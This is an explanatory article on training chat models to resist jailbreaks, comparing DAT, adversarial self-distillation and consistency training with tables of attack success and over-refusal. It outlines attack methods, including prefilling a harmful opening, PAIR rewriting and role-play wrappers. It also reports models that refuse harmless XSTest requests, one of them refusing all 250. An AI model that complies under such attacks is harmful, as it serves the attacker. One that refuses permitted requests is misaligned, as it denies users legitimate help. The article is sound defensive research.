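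They then tried five attacks on each of 100 new requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, an open chat model, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests after the older training and on 18% after DAT. Both parts of the method mattered. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests after training on the generated prompts without the embedding attack, and on 36% after the full method.

DAT therefore improves the search for attacked inputs, but it still trains the model toward a single refusal. In classification terms, that refusal is a hard label, because training gives no credit to any other output, even an equally good refusal in different words.

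### What a fixed reply leaves open

Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that training a model to reply "Sorry, I can't do that." can't determine how it behaves once its reply has begun differently. The training adjusts the probability of "Sorry" at the start and of each later token given the refusal so far, but the loss doesn't measure what the model would write after "Sure".

For example, suppose two models begin their reply to an attacked request with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time and "Sure" 0.1% of the time. After "Sorry", both always complete the fixed refusal. After "Sure", model A still always refuses, while model B always gives the harmful answer.

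| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the fixed refusal | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of refusing | 100% | 99.9% |
| Chance of refusing if a new attack makes "Sure" 50% likely | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of refusing if the attacker writes "Sure" for the model | 100% | 0% |

The models have the same training loss, and an ordinary test would show almost no difference between them. "Adversarial Self-Distillation" generalises this example by proving that, for any opening that never occurs in training, there are two models with equal loss, one that always recovers after that opening and one that never does.

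A loss term that pushes the model away from a harmful reply only lowers the probability of each next token in that particular text. The probability removed can go to a token that begins a refusal, to a different wording of the harmful answer, or to nonsense. The loss is the same in all three cases, so the term doesn't train the model to say anything in particular instead.

The proof assumes that a model's probabilities after one opening can change without affecting those after another. Real networks use the same weights for every opening, so training on one refusal may well teach a model to refuse after other openings too. Experiments are needed to find out how a trained model behaves, because the proof only shows what the objective does not require.

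Qi and colleagues had already trained a model to return to a refusal after harmful openings, but they chose the openings in advance. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead use the openings that the model itself writes under attack.

### The model as its own teacher

Their method, Adversarial Self-Distillation, relies on a model often refusing a plainly worded request and then complying with an altered version. The response to the plain request can then serve as the target for the altered one. Two copies of the model start each round with the same weights. The teacher stays frozen and sees the plain request, while the student sees the attacked request and learns. One round works as follows:

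1. Give the teacher each plain harmful request, and drop the requests that it answers harmfully.
2. Attack the current model with several methods, and keep altered requests that produce harmful replies.
3. Let the student write a reply to an altered request by sampling, and continue only if a judge model finds the reply harmful.
4. At every position in that reply, show the teacher the plain request followed by the tokens the student has written so far, and record the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
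5. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each of those positions.
6. Do the same with harmless prompts, where both copies see the same prompt, so that the student keeps its ordinary behaviour.
7. Make the trained student the starting point for both copies in the next round.

The fourth step distinguishes the method from copying a refusal. If the student has written "Sure, here is", the teacher has to continue from those words rather than start again with "Sorry". But the teacher has the plain request in its context, and its likely continuations often lead back to a refusal.

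The gap between the two copies at each position is a KL divergence weighted by the student's probabilities. Suppose that, after "Sure, here is", the student continues the harmful answer with probability 0.9 and breaks off with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The gap is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Training can lower the gap by making the student break off more often. To save memory, the actual loss treats all tokens outside the teacher's 100 most likely as a single token.

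Weighting the loss by the attacked student's probabilities concentrates it on harmful continuations that the student is likely to write and the teacher is not. Virtual adversarial training uses the clean probabilities as weights instead.

If K is the KL divergence between the two copies' complete continuations after some opening, their chances of going on to refuse differ by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1, so if the teacher goes on to refuse 90% of the time, the student does so at least 80% of the time. At K = 2 or more, the bound no longer limits the difference. The training loss only approximates K, because it averages over positions and skips replies that the judge labels harmless.

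### Two targets compared

Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for five rounds and tested it alongside the released DAT version. They ran five attacks on each of 100 harmful requests that had not appeared in training. They also sampled 1,000 replies to each request in its plain form. To measure unnecessary refusals, they used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, that resemble harmful ones.

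| | Undefended | DAT | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests broken by at least one attack | 100% | 44% | 14% |
| Distinct replies among 100,000 samples | 99,699 | 268 | 99,981 |
| Share of samples taken up by the most common reply | 0.03% | 99.66% | 0.01% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 84% | 50% | 31% |

The training target clearly affected the replies. The model trained with DAT answered nearly all harmful requests with the same string, while the self-distilled model almost never repeated itself.

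A second measurement compares the probability each model assigns to the same fixed texts after a harmful request. The figures are changes in average log-probability per token relative to the undefended model.

| Text | DAT | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own usual refusals | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Other models' usual refusals | −32.8 | +1.6 |
| Generic refusals | −45.5 | +0.8 |
| Harmful answers | −105.8 | −0.8 |

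DAT made its own refusal more likely and almost every other text less likely, including other good refusals. The penalty on harmful replies may be part of the reason. A logarithm can fall without limit, so the model can keep lowering the loss by making an already improbable text even less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues weakened both terms of the loss beyond a cut-off to prevent this, but Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs because robustness improved without them. Even the self-distilled model's change of −0.8 per token makes a harmful answer several hundred thousand times less likely over 16 tokens.

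The drop from 44% to 14% is harder to attribute to the target. DAT scored 18% in its own paper, and the difference comes mainly from PAIR, a rewriting attack. PAIR succeeded on none of the 100 requests in the test by Hu and colleagues but on 35 in the later test, which used a more effective version of the attack. The self-distilled model had trained against PAIR and the other test attacks, though on different requests. DAT had not trained against PAIR. On prompts from the diffusion model, which DAT did train on, both models failed on 11% of requests.

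A model doesn't need varied refusals to achieve a low attack success rate either. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues applied two rounds of self-distillation to the DAT model, at least one attack succeeded on only 1% of requests, yet the resulting model gave just 77 distinct replies in 100,000 samples. The DAT model was the teacher, so the student learned its single refusal.

### Can the models recover from a bad start?

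The researchers tested the claim about other openings more directly. They took 59 harmful answers that the undefended Qwen model had written, started each trained model's reply with the first few tokens of an answer, and let the model continue.

With no tokens supplied, both trained models almost always refused. With eight tokens, the self-distilled model still refused in a substantial share of cases, while the DAT model no longer refused directly. But the DAT model seldom went on to give the harmful answer. It mostly stopped after a few words or kept repeating the same token. This fits the argument that its training left these continuations unspecified, and also shows that unspecified continuations aren't necessarily dangerous.

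Self-distillation's advantage in recovery did not appear in the same test on Llama 3 8B, the second of the two models tested. After eight supplied tokens, both trained models complied 9% of the time, and DAT refused explicitly more often (16% against 6%). After 16 tokens, the self-distilled model complied slightly more often (13% against 11%).

### Refusing more can pass for robustness

A chat model that refuses every request is equivalent to a classifier that gives every picture the same label, and adversarial training can easily produce one. Akhondzadeh and colleagues showed this by training Llama 3 8B without the harmless prompts. They also tested a simpler method, which trains the model to reproduce word for word the teacher's most probable reply to the plain request. All four trained models in the table had one round of training.

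| Training | Harmful requests broken | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.0% |
| Self-distillation with harmless prompts | 98% | 75.6% |
| Self-distillation without harmless prompts | 1% | 0.0% |
| Copying the teacher's reply, with harmless prompts | 51% | 40.4% |
| Copying the teacher's reply, without harmless prompts | 4% | 1.2% |

The second model in the table's self-distilled pair resisted nearly every attack, but it also refused all 250 harmless requests. Its MMLU score fell only slightly with training, from 63.8% to 63.0%. Multiple-choice tests therefore don't reveal the problem, perhaps because choosing a letter leaves little room for a refusal.

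Xhonneux and colleagues had found another reason that tests can miss a model's refusals of harmless requests. Earlier researchers checked safety with prompts in the chat format used for real users' messages, but checked usefulness without that format. When both were tested in the chat format, a model trained with the earlier token-swapping method often refused harmless requests.

Including harmless prompts in training reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. On Qwen, the self-distilled model refused more often than the DAT model in eight of XSTest's ten categories.

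| XSTest category | Undefended | DAT | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 8% refused | 20% | 68% |
| Harmless targets | 4% refused | 36% | 80% |
| Figurative language | 4% refused | 28% | 64% |
| Historical events | 0% refused | 56% | 44% |

Many of these refusals seem to be triggered by words such as "kill" rather than by the meaning of the request. Of the DAT model's 123 refusals, 112 were flat, whereas 169 of the self-distilled model's 170 were indirect. In one of its refusals, the self-distilled model called it inappropriate to terminate a Python process and then gave the commands for doing so. XSTest consists entirely of requests that look suspicious, so refusal rates in everyday use would be lower.

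On Qwen, then, some of the lower attack success may come from refusing more. The fairest comparison would be between models that answer the same share of harmless requests, and the Llama results come close to that. After seven rounds, the self-distilled Llama answered 44.0% of XSTest requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 8% of harmful requests, compared with 42.4% and 47% for DAT. After five rounds, the figures were 56.8% and 23%, also better than DAT on both. Over-refusal therefore can't explain the whole improvement on Llama. But half of the harmless prompts used to train this version were chosen because they resemble harmful ones, which probably helped on XSTest, and the training attacks still differed. Each result also comes from a single training run.

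### Consistency training

A year earlier, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind had used a model's own clean response as a target in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They paired a plain request with a wrapped version that added something the model should ignore, such as an instruction to play a character. They recorded the model's reply to the plain request and trained the model to give the same reply, token by token, to the wrapped one.

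This is also a hard label, but it comes from the model itself and differs from request to request. The method makes one pass through the data, using wrappers prepared in advance. It doesn't search for the worst wrapper during training, so it isn't solving a min-max problem.

Training reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of clearly harmful requests. The tests included wrappers that had not appeared in training. The model also became noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful, answering 75.5% of them after training. Irpan and colleagues had left out the usual training examples that discourage such refusals and had picked the final version by a score that balanced safety and helpfulness. Other settings improved safety less, but with less loss of helpfulness.

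They also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its replies. Jailbreaks still succeeded against the resulting model 38.1% of the time on average over two benchmarks, compared with 5.7% for matching replies, but it answered 88.3% of the harmless requests.

The same approach also reduces sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with an opinion that the user has stated. A fixed refusal would be useless as a training target here, since the model ought to answer. Irpan and colleagues added a user's preference for a wrong option to multiple-choice questions and trained models to answer as they would have without it. The models then followed the user's suggestion less often and were no less accurate on ordinary questions.

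Fresh replies also keep the target up to date. If a developer changes the rules about what the model should decline, the model's clean responses change too, while training on stored answers would still teach the old rules. The evidence is mixed on whether old answers also make a model less capable. Training on replies from GPT-3.5 did worse than training on the model's own in the sycophancy tests, but replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes worked better than fresh ones in the jailbreak tests.

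### When the clean response is wrong

Both methods assume that the model already behaves well when nobody attacks it. If it answers a plainly worded harmful request, training it to be consistent would teach it to answer the disguised versions too. Similarly, a classifier that labels a cat as a dog would learn to give the same wrong label to every perturbed version of the image.

Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when the request was wrapped in an attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues dropped requests that the teacher answered harmfully, and for the main Llama runs they also told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. In those runs, the developer supplies the judgement that a label would otherwise provide, so the training target is no longer simply the model's own response. Someone also has to decide which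 requests belong in the harmful set.

A single harmless reply can also hide the problem. When the researchers sampled each of the 100 plain requests 1,000 times, the undefended Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 37 of them. After self-distillation, repeated sampling still succeeded on 5% of requests, more than any other attack, but it never succeeded against DAT. A teacher that occasionally complies passes some of that probability on to the model trained on its replies, which training on a fixed refusal avoids.

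For factual questions, the clean response may be wrong without anyone noticing. Irpan and colleagues train for consistency on questions the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right, so a model could learn to keep its own wrong answer when a user suggests another. They warn that it may learn to ignore too much of the prompt. The user's suggestion was always wrong in their training data, but a real user may be right.
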